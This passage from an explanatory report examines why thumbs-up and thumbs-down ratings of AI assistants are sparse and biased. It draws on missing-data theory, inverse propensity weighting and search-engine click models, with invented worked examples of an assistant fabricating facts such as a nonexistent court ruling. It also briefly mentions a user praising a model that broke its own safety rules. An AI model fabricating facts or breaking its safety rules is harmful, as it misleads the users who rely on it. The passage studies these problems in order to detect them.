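### Tasks, timing and strength of feeling

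Several kinds of evidence suggest that *rating propensity*, the probability that an answer receives any rating, varies between answers. If it were the same for every answer, it would matter less, because ratings would be scarce but representative and a developer with enough users could wait for more.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ratings by task. It is based on American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from the first nine months of 2024. The researchers drew one sample of about 100,000 conversations at random and another of the same size from conversations with at least one thumbs rating. They sorted both into 332 work activities and calculated the share of rated conversations with positive feedback for each activity. That share was highest for writing, explaining and communicating, and lowest for tasks such as generating images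 and analysing data.

Tomlinson and colleagues warned that selection bias could be strong, because some users and tasks may be much more likely than others to attract ratings. They therefore based most of their analysis on the random sample. They also had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task, which they could do for unrated conversations too. Across activities, these judgements correlated strongly with the share of positive feedback (above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

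That is somewhat useful to a developer who wants to know which tasks go well, but much less useful for finding fabrications, because both the tenant and a model that reads only the conversation would probably count the tenant's question as answered.

A similar problem affects a finding from OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. According to a passage quoted by National Review, "asking" messages, in which users seek information or advice, score higher in direct user feedback than other messages. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at producing code or documents, but the gap could also arise because users notice a broken program more readily than a false fact.

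Feedback also depends on how far a conversation has gone. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), conversations in which users typed a reaction to an answer averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole collection. Part of this gap exists because users must send a second message to react in writing. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that feedback made up more than half of what users wrote late in long conversations, and Meta has found that thumbs-ups cluster at the end of chats. At Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones.

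Many fabrications will occur in much shorter exchanges. About a third of the conversations in the Google logs contained a single request, and the tenant's first conversation was only slightly longer.

Strength of feeling is the oldest known source of bias in voluntary ratings. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) reported that products on Amazon commonly had many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between, which looks like a J on a chart. They explained that people mostly buy things they expect to like, and that buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than buyers who found the product acceptable. When the researchers had everyone in a group rate the same product, more of the ratings were moderate.

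Both reasons plausibly apply to assistants. People who dislike an assistant stop using it, and in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating. Moderate opinions are harder to express with thumbs than with stars, because thumbs buttons have no equivalent of three stars. A user who finds one doubtful date in an otherwise helpful answer may well decide that the answer deserves neither thumb, so the date goes unreported.

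The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs varies by product. Thumbs-ups made up 75.7% of the ratings that Anthropic analysed from October 2024, whereas BlenderBot's users gave almost as many thumbs-downs as thumbs-ups. Most users gave no rating, so neither figure includes their opinions.

### What a thumbs-down can mean

Even if the tenant presses thumbs-down, the developer has to work out why. The assistant could have said something false, written too much, given unwelcome news, replied slowly or refused to draft a threatening letter.

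BlenderBot's users chose a reason from a menu after each thumbs-down, which gives some idea of why people reject answers. For the larger version of BlenderBot 3, about 38% of thumbs-downs were for messages that were off topic or ignored the user, and 37% were for messages that were "nonsensical / incorrect". The rest were for rudeness, apparent advertising and other reasons. The second category combines falsehood with gibberish, which this 2022 chatbot produced often. A fluent modern assistant produces much less gibberish, so we can't assume these proportions apply to it, but its users have other reasons to complain.

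When Meta showed paid reviewers rated messages from the smaller version, the reviewers disagreed with 21% of the thumbs-downs and 30% of the thumbs-ups. In the Alexa Prize work, users' scores did not correlate with the praise and criticism they had voiced during the conversation.

The ambiguity of a thumbs-down can matter a lot even when fabrications annoy people far more than anything else does. In an invented example, users notice a fabrication in 100 out of 10,000 answers and give 10 of those a thumbs-down. They also give a thumbs-down to 0.5% of the other 9,900 answers, or about 50, for all other reasons combined. A noticed fabrication is then 20 times as likely as any other answer to get a thumbs-down, but a developer who treated every thumbs-down as a report of a fabrication would be wrong five times out of six.

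Users can explain a rating in a written comment, but fewer people write comments than use the thumbs buttons. Of the 400 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had used the buttons, 152 had ever added a comment. When asked what kind of feedback was most useful, those 152 mostly mentioned technical faults, including incorrect information, and the system's general performance. They mentioned hallucinations less often.

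### Insincere raters

All of this assumes that people rate honestly, but some do not, and public chatbots have long attracted users who try to teach them bad habits. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured how much such "trolls" could harm a small model learning to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones. The model learned from 200 messages labelled by simulated users, about ten per user. It got 4% of its test cases wrong when all the users were honest, and 31% wrong when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

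To find the trolls, the researchers compared each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. Removing the labels that disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate to 19%. Also removing everything from users who disagreed too often cut it to 12%, because trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly. But the method raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

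Sincere approval can also be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, the prompts that led to written praise were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In one example, the user was pleased because the model had broken its own safety rules.

Filtering out trolls would be harder with thumbs ratings than it was in these experiments, because it requires several ratings from each person, and the developers at Google gave about one rating for every two people in nine weeks. The filter also treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith. If most users believe an invented ruling and approve of it, a model trained on their ratings will predict a thumbs-up, and the filter may discard the thumbs-down from a tenant who looked the case up.

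## Ratings that are missing not at random

Developers at Google rated about 0.6% of the answers they received from their coding assistant. Pollsters can learn a lot about a country from a thousand well-chosen people, so a small sample can still be a good one. Whether the rated answers represent the rest depends on why the rest were not rated.

### Three ways for a rating to be missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians following Rubin distinguish three kinds of missing data, and each could occur in an assistant's log:

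- *Missing completely at random*: every answer has the same chance of lacking a rating. Suppose the assistant demands a rating after one answer in a hundred, which it picks by lottery, and every user complies.
- *Missing at random*: the chance varies, but only with things the developer has recorded. Suppose users rate answers about code more often than answers about law, the log shows the topic, and within each topic contented and annoyed users are equally likely to rate.
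- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on the unseen rating itself, even after the developer takes everything recorded into account. Suppose that among tenants who ask the same question and get the same answer, the annoyed ones press a button more often than the contented ones.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to the theory, illustrates the same distinctions with a weighing scale. Readings are MCAR if some are missing because the battery ran out, MAR if the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and the surface was recorded, and MNAR if it fails more often with heavy objects.

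The name "missing at random" is confusing because the ratings users do give can still be very unrepresentative. Suppose half of all questions concern code and half concern law, and users are satisfied with 60% of the code answers and 90% of the legal ones. If they rate 2% of the code answers and 0.5% of the legal ones, 66% of the logged ratings will be positive, although users are satisfied with 75% of the answers. The developer can fix this by calculating approval separately for each topic and averaging the two figures.

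That repair fails if satisfied users rate 0.5% of legal answers and dissatisfied users rate 2%. If 90% of users are satisfied, the log then shows only 69% approval for legal answers, and it looks exactly like the log for a topic on which 69% are satisfied and everyone rates equally often. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) makes the general point that the observed ratings in satisfaction surveys usually cannot determine the true average. For AI assistants, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users are over-represented among raters.

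### Songs people chose to rate

Researchers have to get people to rate things they would otherwise have skipped to find out what the missing ratings would have been. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) did this with listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service. Listeners could rate songs from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played next.

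Over three weeks in 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study. Each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, each with a 30-second clip. The researchers focused on 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs in normal use, to compare the songs people had chosen to rate with songs assigned at random.

About 40% of the ratings for chosen songs were four or five stars, compared with about 9% for random songs, according to figures from Liu et al. (2023) in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) reports that one star was the most common rating for chosen songs, followed by five stars, whereas ratings for random songs became less common with each additional star.

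In a survey before the random songs, 65% of listeners said their opinions of songs affected which ones they rated. When asked how often they rated songs, 94% answered "very often" for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and only 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems* (2011), attribute this to LaunchCast's design, in which rating a song was the listener's only way to hear it more or less often. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what people gain by rating. Users gain almost nothing by giving an AI assistant a thumbs-down, so their feedback may not follow LaunchCast's pattern, although it very likely has some bias.

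The team could also use the random songs to estimate rating propensities. If listeners would give five stars to 2% of all songs, and five-star ratings exist for 0.45% of all listener-song pairs, the propensity for five-star songs is 0.45 divided by 2, or 22.5%. The team found that figure for five-star songs, and 6.3%, 2.7%, 1.1% and 1.4% for songs worth four, three, two and one stars. A listener was about 16 times as likely to have rated a five-star song as a one-star song, probably in large part because the station seldom played people songs they disliked. An assistant's users, however, have received every answer in the log, so the propensity covers only their decision to rate.

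Listeners rated the same song both in normal use and in Marlin and colleagues' study about 1,700 times. The two ratings mostly agreed, so the study's setting had not made people unusually harsh. But different totals are not conclusive evidence that ratings are missing not at random, because a listener's other recorded ratings might explain which songs that listener went on to rate, so Marlin and colleagues base their case on the totals and the survey together.

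The bias also made predictions less accurate. A model that ignored the reasons for missing ratings was wrong by 1.21 stars on average when it predicted ratings for random songs. Adding the five estimated propensities cut the error to 0.71 stars, but most of this improvement depended on having some random ratings. When the model had to learn the propensities itself, mainly from the songs people had chosen, it improved much less, apparently because it treated almost every missing rating as two stars.

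A developer might not notice the damage, because the usual test of such a model is to hide some of the existing ratings and see how well the model predicts them. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) found that the model that ignored missingness predicted ratings best for songs people had chosen, but not for random songs. *Recommender Systems* gives the extreme hypothetical case, in which people only ever submit five-star ratings. A model trained on them predicts five stars for everything and passes the usual test with no errors, even if every unrated item deserves one star. A reward model could likewise predict held-back thumbs ratings accurately and still be wrong about responses nobody rated.

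### Inverse propensity weighting

If a developer knows how likely each answer was to be rated, a simple way to correct for missing ratings is *inverse propensity weighting*. It weights each rated answer by 1 divided by that probability, so that the answer also represents similar ones that nobody rated. An answer that had a 5% chance of being rated counts 20 times, and one that had a 50% chance counts twice.

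Suppose there are *N* answers and the developer wants the share that satisfied their users, which is the average of *S*. Write *p*ᵢ for the rating propensity of answer *i*. The weighted estimate adds up *F*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ over the rated answers and divides by *N*:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *R*ᵢ *F*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

Unrated answers have *R*ᵢ = 0 and add nothing. For rated answers, *F*ᵢ equals *S*ᵢ if users are sincere. The average value of *R*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ, by the definition of a propensity, so over many repetitions of the same log the estimate averages

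(1/*N*) × Σ *p*ᵢ *S*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ
= (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ,

which is the true share of satisfied users. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The proof works even if *p*ᵢ depends on *S*ᵢ, so weighting can in principle handle ratings that are missing not at random.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied the weighting method to recommendation systems. They first tested it on film ratings whose gaps they had filled in artificially, so that they knew every true rating. They then revealed only 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films and had a true average error of 0.102 stars. Another wrongly gave five stars to some four-star films and had a true average error of 0.026. A plain average over the revealed ratings put these errors at 0.011 and 0.173, making the worse predictions look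 better, because one-star films were rarely among the revealed ratings. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

Schnabel and colleagues then trained a standard prediction model on real data, with and without weights. On the Yahoo! Music data, weighting reduced the average error for random songs from 1.154 to 0.810 stars. They also asked 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online store and then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error on the random coats less, from 0.920 to 0.860.

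The benefit of weighting also depends on what the developer wants to predict. Liu et al. tested whether a weighted model could distinguish songs that a listener would give four or five stars from the rest. On the Yahoo! data, its AUC was 0.730, barely above the unweighted model's 0.728. Weighting can therefore make predicted ratings more realistic on average while doing little to separate good items from bad ones, as a developer must do to find fabrications.

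### What the method requires

The proof holds only if the developer knows the propensities and none of them is zero. If some users never rate anything, weighting cannot correct for their absence because they have no ratings to weight.

A developer can easily know the propensities when it controls them, for example by having software pick at random which users to ask. When users decide for themselves whether to rate, the developer has to estimate the propensities. For the Yahoo! data, Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700, to estimate how common each star value was among all songs. For the coats, they predicted which items each shopper would rate from recorded facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. This works only if those facts explain which ratings are missing. *PUID* (2026) warns that they often do not, because unrecorded influences make the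 estimated propensities differ from the true ones.

Unrecorded influences can badly mislead a medical model. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm certain heart conditions only in patients they select for an invasive test, so the models learn only from those patients. Three models predicted which tested patients would receive a stent or bypass with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, the models' scores predicted serious heart events within 30 days with AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance (0.5).

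Schubert and colleagues attribute this to doctors using information the model lacks. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms. A normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and the model learns that false association. Weights calculated from the ECG alone would not help, since two patients with the same ECG would get the same weight whatever their symptoms.

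An assistant's log has the same gap. One tenant may press thumbs-down because a housing adviser has just said that the ruling it cited does not exist, while another believes the same answer. If the first tenant never mentions the adviser in the conversation, weights calculated from the conversation will be the same for both tenants, even though their propensities to rate the answer differ.

Schnabel and colleagues also derived the bias caused by a wrong propensity estimate. An answer with true propensity *p* and estimated propensity *q* counts on average *p*/*q* times instead of once. If the developer assumes a 1% propensity for users who actually rate 4% of answers, each answer those users receive counts four times on average.

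### Why tiny propensities are a problem

Even perfectly known propensities give unreliable estimates when they are very small. If 100,000 answers on an obscure subject each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of being rated, there will be two ratings on average, and each will count 50,000 times. The weighted total is therefore correct on average, at 100,000, but it will usually be wrong in any particular log. About 14% of the time there will be no ratings and the total will be zero. With one rating it will be 50,000, and with three it will be 150,000.

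An answer that satisfied its user contributes either 0 or 1/*p* to the weighted sum, where *p* is the propensity, and the variance of that contribution is (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a propensity of 50% the variance is 1, and at 0.1% it is 999. Schnabel and colleagues proved a limit on the estimate's likely error. When all propensities are equal, the limit is proportional to 1/(*p*√*N*), where *N* is the number of possible ratings. If users become half as likely to rate, the developer therefore needs four times as many answers to keep the same guarantee. When propensities are unequal, the limit can be much looser, even if the total number of ratings is the same.

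Developers can reduce the instability by deliberately overestimating the smallest propensities. This stops any one rating from counting tens of thousands of times, but it gives too little weight to people who hardly ever rate. Developers can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which often steadies the estimate but introduces a small bias.

### An invented example with a million answers

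All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant answers 1,000,000 factual questions and fabricates 50,000 of the answers. Users notice 5,000 of the fabrications. A noticed fabrication gets a thumbs-down 4% of the time and never a thumbs-up. Every other answer, true or false, gets a thumbs-up 0.5% of the time and a thumbs-down 0.2% of the time, for reasons such as tone or length.

| Answers | Number | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs | Approval among rated answers |
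|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 950,000 | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |
| Unnoticed fabrications | 45,000 | 225 | 90 | 71% |
| Noticed fabrications | 5,000 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4,975 | 2,190 | 69% |

The log contains 2,190 thumbs-downs, of which 290, or 13%, are on fabrications. In 90 of those 290 cases, the user disliked something else about the answer. A thumbs-down is still informative, since only 5% of all answers are fabrications. But the 45,000 unnoticed fabrications have the same approval rate as true answers.

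With perfect weights, each rating of a noticed fabrication would count 1/0.04, or 25 times, and every other rating would count 1/0.007, or about 143 times. No real developer could assign these weights, because that requires knowing which thumbs-downs came from users who had noticed a fabrication. If the developer instead used a single propensity of 0.7% for every answer, the 200 ratings of noticed fabrications would stand for nearly 29,000 answers instead of 5,000.

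| Answers | Ratings | Answers they stand for | Weighted thumbs-ups | Weighted thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6,650 | 950,000 | 678,571 | 271,429 |
| Unnoticed fabrications | 315 | 45,000 | 32,143 | 12,857 |
| Noticed fabrications | 200 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The weights work as proved. The ratings of noticed fabrications now represent exactly 5,000 answers and those of unnoticed fabrications exactly 45,000, so the developer has an accurate picture of what all the users thought. But the unnoticed fabrications still have 71% approval and still look like true answers.

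The weighted log is less useful than the raw one for finding fabrications, which account for 13% of the raw thumbs-downs but only 6% of the weighted ones. Users who noticed a fabrication were more likely than others to rate, so they were over-represented in the raw log. Correct weights reduce their influence, which is appropriate for measuring satisfaction but makes fabrications harder to find.

### Missing ratings and mistaken ratings

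Weighting can correct for missing ratings because a similar user's rating can stand in for one the developer never received. It cannot correct a sincere rating that rests on a false belief, such as the tenant's approval of a ruling that does not exist. Counting that approval 143 times only repeats the mistake. The proof of unbiasedness contains *S* but not *Y*, so it has no bearing on whether the answer was true.

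Yahoo wanted to know which songs LaunchCast's listeners liked, and listeners could not be mistaken about that, so a random sample of their ratings gave the researchers accurate answers. A random sample of assistant users would show only how many believed the answers they received. The success of weighting in recommendation systems therefore supports using it to measure satisfaction with an assistant, but gives no reason to expect that it will uncover fabrications users believe.

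Medical statisticians also treat the two problems separately. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (Shen, Isenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses health records in which some diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease are wrong. Only a brain examination after death can show for certain whether a patient had the disease, and the people who agree to one are not typical patients. The team used propensity weights to correct for who had agreed, but they needed the examination results to correct the diagnoses, because those results showed how often the recorded diagnosis was right.

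Their correction divides by the difference between how often people with the disease have the diagnosis and how often people without the disease do. In the million-answer example, the equivalent rates are the weighted approval of true answers (71.4%) and of all fabrications, noticed or not (64.3%). A developer who knew both could combine them with the overall approval of 71.1% and correctly calculate that 95% of the answers were true.

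This would be of limited help because the two rates differ by only 7.1 percentage points, and dividing by 0.071 multiplies any error in the overall approval by 14. To learn the two rates, the developer would also need an *audit sample*, meaning answers drawn at random and checked for truth by someone other than the user. That sample would already give a direct estimate of how many answers were fabrications. The calculation also wouldn't show which answers were false. For a kind of fabrication that users never notice, both rates would be 71.4%, and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

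### What changes when users notice more

The results improve when users notice a larger share of the fabrications. The next table changes only that share in the invented example.

| Share of fabrications noticed | Thumbs-downs that fall on fabrications | Weighted approval of fabrications | Fabrications that look like true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 71% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 13% | 64% | 45,000 |
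| 30% | 26% | 50% | 35,000 |
| 50% | 36% | 36% | 25,000 |
| 90% | 49% | 7% | 5,000 |
| 100% | 51% | 0% | 0 |

When users notice no fabrications, a thumbs-down gives no information about fabrication, because 5% of the answers with a thumbs-down are fabrications, the same share as among all answers. When users notice 30% of fabrications, about one thumbs-down in four points to a fabrication, which could make those answers worth reviewing. When they notice 90%, true answers have ten times the approval rate of fabrications, and training a model on the weighted ratings would strongly discourage fabrication. Even when users notice every fabrication, nearly half of the thumbs-downs fall on true answers, because there are far more true answers.

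The average share of fabrications that users notice can hide large differences between kinds of fabrication. Suppose half of an assistant's fabrications are invented functions in code, which users always catch, and half are invented medical details, which they never catch. Users then notice 50% of fabrications overall, but the table's 50% row describes neither kind. Weighted approval is 0% for the functions and 71% for the medical details, so training on these ratings would discourage the assistant from inventing functions but not from inventing medical details.

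## What search engines learned from biased clicks

Search companies have spent more than two decades learning from feedback that is mostly missing and often misleading. They can treat a click on a result as weak evidence in its favour. Clicks are voluntary, like thumbs ratings, but they are far more plentiful because clicking is how a searcher reaches a page. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, analysed a sample of sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found at least one click in 47% of them. Developers at Google rated 2% of their conversations with the coding assistant.

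### Where searchers look and what they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings in the first phase looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the top one much more. They often did not look at results further down. Before clicking on the top result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time and at the fifth 9%.

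In the second phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results for some of 22 new students. One group saw Google's normal ranking, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students reported suspecting anything when asked afterwards.

Students who saw the reversed page looked further down the list. The average rank of the results they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66 on normal pages, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Clicks therefore do respond to quality. But reversing a list of ten moves a result from around rank 2.7 to around rank 8.3, so the average rank rose by only roughly a quarter of what it should have if quality alone had guided the students.

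The researchers also asked judges to compare the results without knowing Google's order. On normal pages, when the top result was better than the second and a student clicked on only one of the two, the student chose the top one 19 times out of 20. When the second result was better, students chose it only 2 times out of 7. In the swapped group, they chose a better second result 7 times out of 17. The samples are small, but they suggest that students clicked on the top result partly because Google had put it there. Joachims and colleagues called this *trust bias*.

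Clicks also depended on the rest of the page. Students who saw reversed pages clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant, apparently because they had less to choose from. Similarly, users accustomed to a poor assistant may approve answers that users of a better one would reject.

The researchers got more reliable information by comparing results on the same page. If a student skipped the second result and clicked the third, the researchers inferred a preference for the third. These inferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time in the first phase, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. A chat usually shows one answer, so users can't skip one answer and choose another.

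Another of their comparisons shows how feedback can look accurate when it contains no judgement. They tried inferring that students preferred a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it. On normal pages, someone who always blindly clicked the top result would have agreed with the judges 62% of the time, because Google had usually put the better result first. Thumbs ratings can mislead in the same way. If 95% of an assistant's answers are true, a user who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no fabrications.

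### Separating what people saw from what they liked

A *click model* is a probability model that separates what a searcher saw from what the searcher found relevant. Many click models start from the *examination hypothesis*, according to which people click on a result only if they see it and judge it relevant:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(judged relevant, if seen)

In the *position-based model*, the chance that a searcher sees a result depends only on its rank. If θₖ is the chance that a searcher looks at rank *k*, and γ is the chance that a searcher who sees a particular result judges it relevant, the chance of a click on that result at rank *k* is θₖγ.

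Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. All of them see the top result, and 300 click on it. Only 200 look as far as the fifth result, and 120 of them click on it. Judged by total clicks, the top result looks two and a half times as good. But 60% of the people who saw the fifth result clicked on it, compared with 30% for the top result, so the fifth is twice as good and should move up.

In the *cascade model*, people read down the page and leave as soon as they find a result worth clicking. If the first four results got 640 clicks, 360 people reached the fifth and a third of them clicked on it. The fifth result still scores slightly higher than the top one, 33% against 30%. The same clicks give very different scores for the fifth result, depending on how the company thinks people read the page.

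In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and recorded how the clicks changed, to find out which model fits. For the first few ranks, the best fit was the cascade model, in which people read down the list and stop at the first result they click. The data did not fit a model in which attention simply declines from rank to rank, or one in which some people click on the top result indiscriminately. The cascade model is still a simplification, since the students in the eye-tracking study had often looked at the result below the one they clicked.

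For an assistant, the counterpart of seeing a result is noticing a fabrication. A user gives a thumbs-down because of a fabrication only after noticing it and deciding to press the button:

P(thumbs-down for a fabrication) = P(noticed) × P(pressed, if noticed)

In the earlier example with a million answers, users noticed 10% of the 50,000 fabrications and marked down 4% of those they noticed. That produced only 200 thumbs-downs of this kind, or 0.4% of the fabrications.

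The comparison is weaker when people miss something. A searcher who never sees the fifth result cannot click on it, so the company lacks that person's opinion of it. But the tenant who misses an invented ruling has read the whole answer and may well give it a thumbs-up. An eye tracker can also show whether a searcher looked at a result, while a developer has no comparable way to record whether a user noticed that a ruling was invented.

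### Measuring the bias by swapping results

A search company can measure how much rank affects clicks by moving results at random. Suppose 30% of searchers click on a result at rank 1, and 6% click on the same result when the company moves it to rank 5. The result is equally relevant in both places, so under the position-based model, searchers look at rank 5 one-fifth as often as rank 1.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used such swaps to estimate propensities for inverse propensity weighting. If a fifth-ranked result is one-fifth as likely to be seen as the top result, each click on it counts five times as much. Their method then ranks the clicked results as high as possible, and penalizes mistakes more when the clicks have larger weights. Only the relative propensities matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number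 leaves the best ranking unchanged.

They first tested the method on simulated clicks, for which they knew the true relevance of every result. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method approached the performance of a system trained on complete human judgements. The unweighted method hardly improved with more data, because the extra clicks had the same bias as the earlier ones. With few clicks, though, the unweighted method did better, because large weights made the weighted one unstable.

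They then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21, and used the clicks to estimate how visible each rank was. They trained the weighted ranking on three weeks of ordinary clicks. To compare two rankings, they merged their results into one list and counted which ranking's results got more clicks. The weighted ranking won 87 queries and lost 48 against the hand-tuned ranking already in use, and won 95 and lost 60 against the unweighted version. The rest were ties.

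Companies can sometimes estimate position bias without deliberately swapping results. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes how to do this with logs from several ranking systems, which may have placed the same result at different ranks. An assistant's developer also has logs from several versions of its model, but these are harder to compare because two versions will usually word an answer differently and may give different facts.

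Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proved that their method can still find the best ranking if people sometimes click on irrelevant results, provided they click on relevant ones more often and neither rate varies with rank. Under those conditions, mistaken clicks shrink the differences between results without changing their order. In one simulation, weighting still improved the ranking when 60% of all clicks were on irrelevant results.

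This is encouraging for thumbs ratings, because it means users don't have to be right most of the time. If they approved 80% of true answers and 70% of fabrications on every subject and in every style, developers could still tell from enough ratings which answers were better. Problems arise when the rate of mistakes varies, as it does when people trust some results more than others.

### Clicks that come from trust

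Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, measured trust bias in searches of Gmail and Google Drive. They added two rates to the position-based model for each rank *k*. A searcher who sees a relevant result clicks on it with probability ε⁺ₖ, and a searcher who sees an irrelevant one clicks on it with probability ε⁻ₖ. The chance of a click becomes

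P(click) = θₖ × [ε⁺ₖγ + ε⁻ₖ(1 − γ)].

Randomly swapping results is not enough to estimate all these numbers. When a result moves from rank 1 to rank 5, fewer people see it and those who do may trust it less, and the drop in clicks combines the two effects. The team instead fitted the model to millions of logged searches, alternating between estimating each result's relevance from its features and estimating the biases that would best explain the clicks.

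People who saw a relevant result clicked on it at nearly the same rate at every rank, but they were much more likely to click on an irrelevant result if it was near the top. In a live test on Gmail with about 100 million queries per method, correcting for this trust in top results increased the share of searches with a click by a small but statistically significant 0.33% compared with weights from random swaps.

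An assistant's confident tone may make users trust an answer, much as a high rank makes them trust a search result. The tenant cannot see the court records, only an answer that names the parties and summarises the judgment without hesitation. None of the studies of trust bias in search tested this comparison, but the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues are consistent with it, since longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. If users' mistakes are as lopsided as they were in Gmail, a confident tone will rarely lead them to reject a true answer but will often lead them to approve a false one.

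Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that weighting alone cannot remove trust bias. Their argument is easier to follow if the chance of a click is written as a straight line:

P(click) = αₖγ + βₖ

Here βₖ is the rate at which people click on a completely irrelevant result at rank *k*, and αₖ is how much that rate rises for a completely relevant one. In the notation of Agarwal and colleagues, αₖ = θₖ(ε⁺ₖ − ε⁻ₖ) and βₖ = θₖε⁻ₖ.

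In an invented example, everybody sees the top result and 20% of people see the fifth. People always click on a relevant result if they see it. If they see an irrelevant one, they click on it 50% of the time when it is at the top and 10% of the time when it is fifth.

| | Top result | Fifth result |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance (γ) | 20% | 50% |
| Share of searchers who click | 60% | 11% |
| Estimate after weighting by visibility | 60% | 55% |
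| αₖ | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| βₖ | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Estimate after subtracting βₖ and dividing by αₖ | 20% | 50% |

Weighting raises the fifth result's score from 11% to 55% but still leaves the worse result on top. No other multiplier for the top rank would solve the problem in general. Half of all searchers click a completely irrelevant result there, and only a multiplier of zero would bring its score down to zero, which would also give good results at that rank a score of zero.

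The *affine correction* subtracts the clicks that come from trust and then rescales what is left. Each time a result appears, the company calculates (*c* − βₖ)/αₖ, where *c* is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It then averages these values. At the top rank in this example, each click adds 1 and each non-click subtracts 1, so 60 clicks and 40 non-clicks in 100 searches give an average of 0.2, the true relevance.

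The correction for mistaken Alzheimer's diagnoses in health records uses the same arithmetic. For an assistant, β would be the approval rate of fabrications in a given tone, and α the extra approval that true answers get in that tone. A developer could not use the same β for every tone. If users approve 70% of fabrications in confident answers and 30% in hedged ones, subtracting the average would leave confident fabrications scored too high and hedged answers too low.

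### What a chat could vary instead of rank

An assistant's developer has no search rankings to swap, but it could randomly vary other things, such as tone. Suppose it words the same legal answer confidently for half of the tenants who ask and cautiously for the other half. If 80% of raters approve of the confident version and 50% approve of the cautious one, tone accounts for 30 percentage points of approval.

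This would measure how strongly tone affects ratings, but it might not help the developer find fabrications. If tenants cannot tell whether the ruling exists, a real ruling and an invented one could both get 80% approval when stated confidently and 50% when stated cautiously. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings would not expose the invented ruling either.

Making answers easier to check would reveal more. Suppose the developer gives a random half of users a link to a court database. Assume that users who notice a fabrication never approve the answer, and that everyone else approves 80% of the time. If the link raises the share who notice an invented ruling from 10% to 60%, approval of that answer falls from 72% to 32%, while approval of a real ruling stays at 80%. The developer could look for answers whose approval drops when users get the link.

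Such an experiment would need many ratings of the same answer, or of answers similar enough to group together. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel describe the same difficulty for click models, which typically need data from many repeats of a search to provide much information about a particular result. Assistants write a new answer for almost every conversation. No link would let a patient check the vitamin claim. For court rulings, the developer could search the database itself and would not need to infer anything from the ratings.

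### What click data cannot settle

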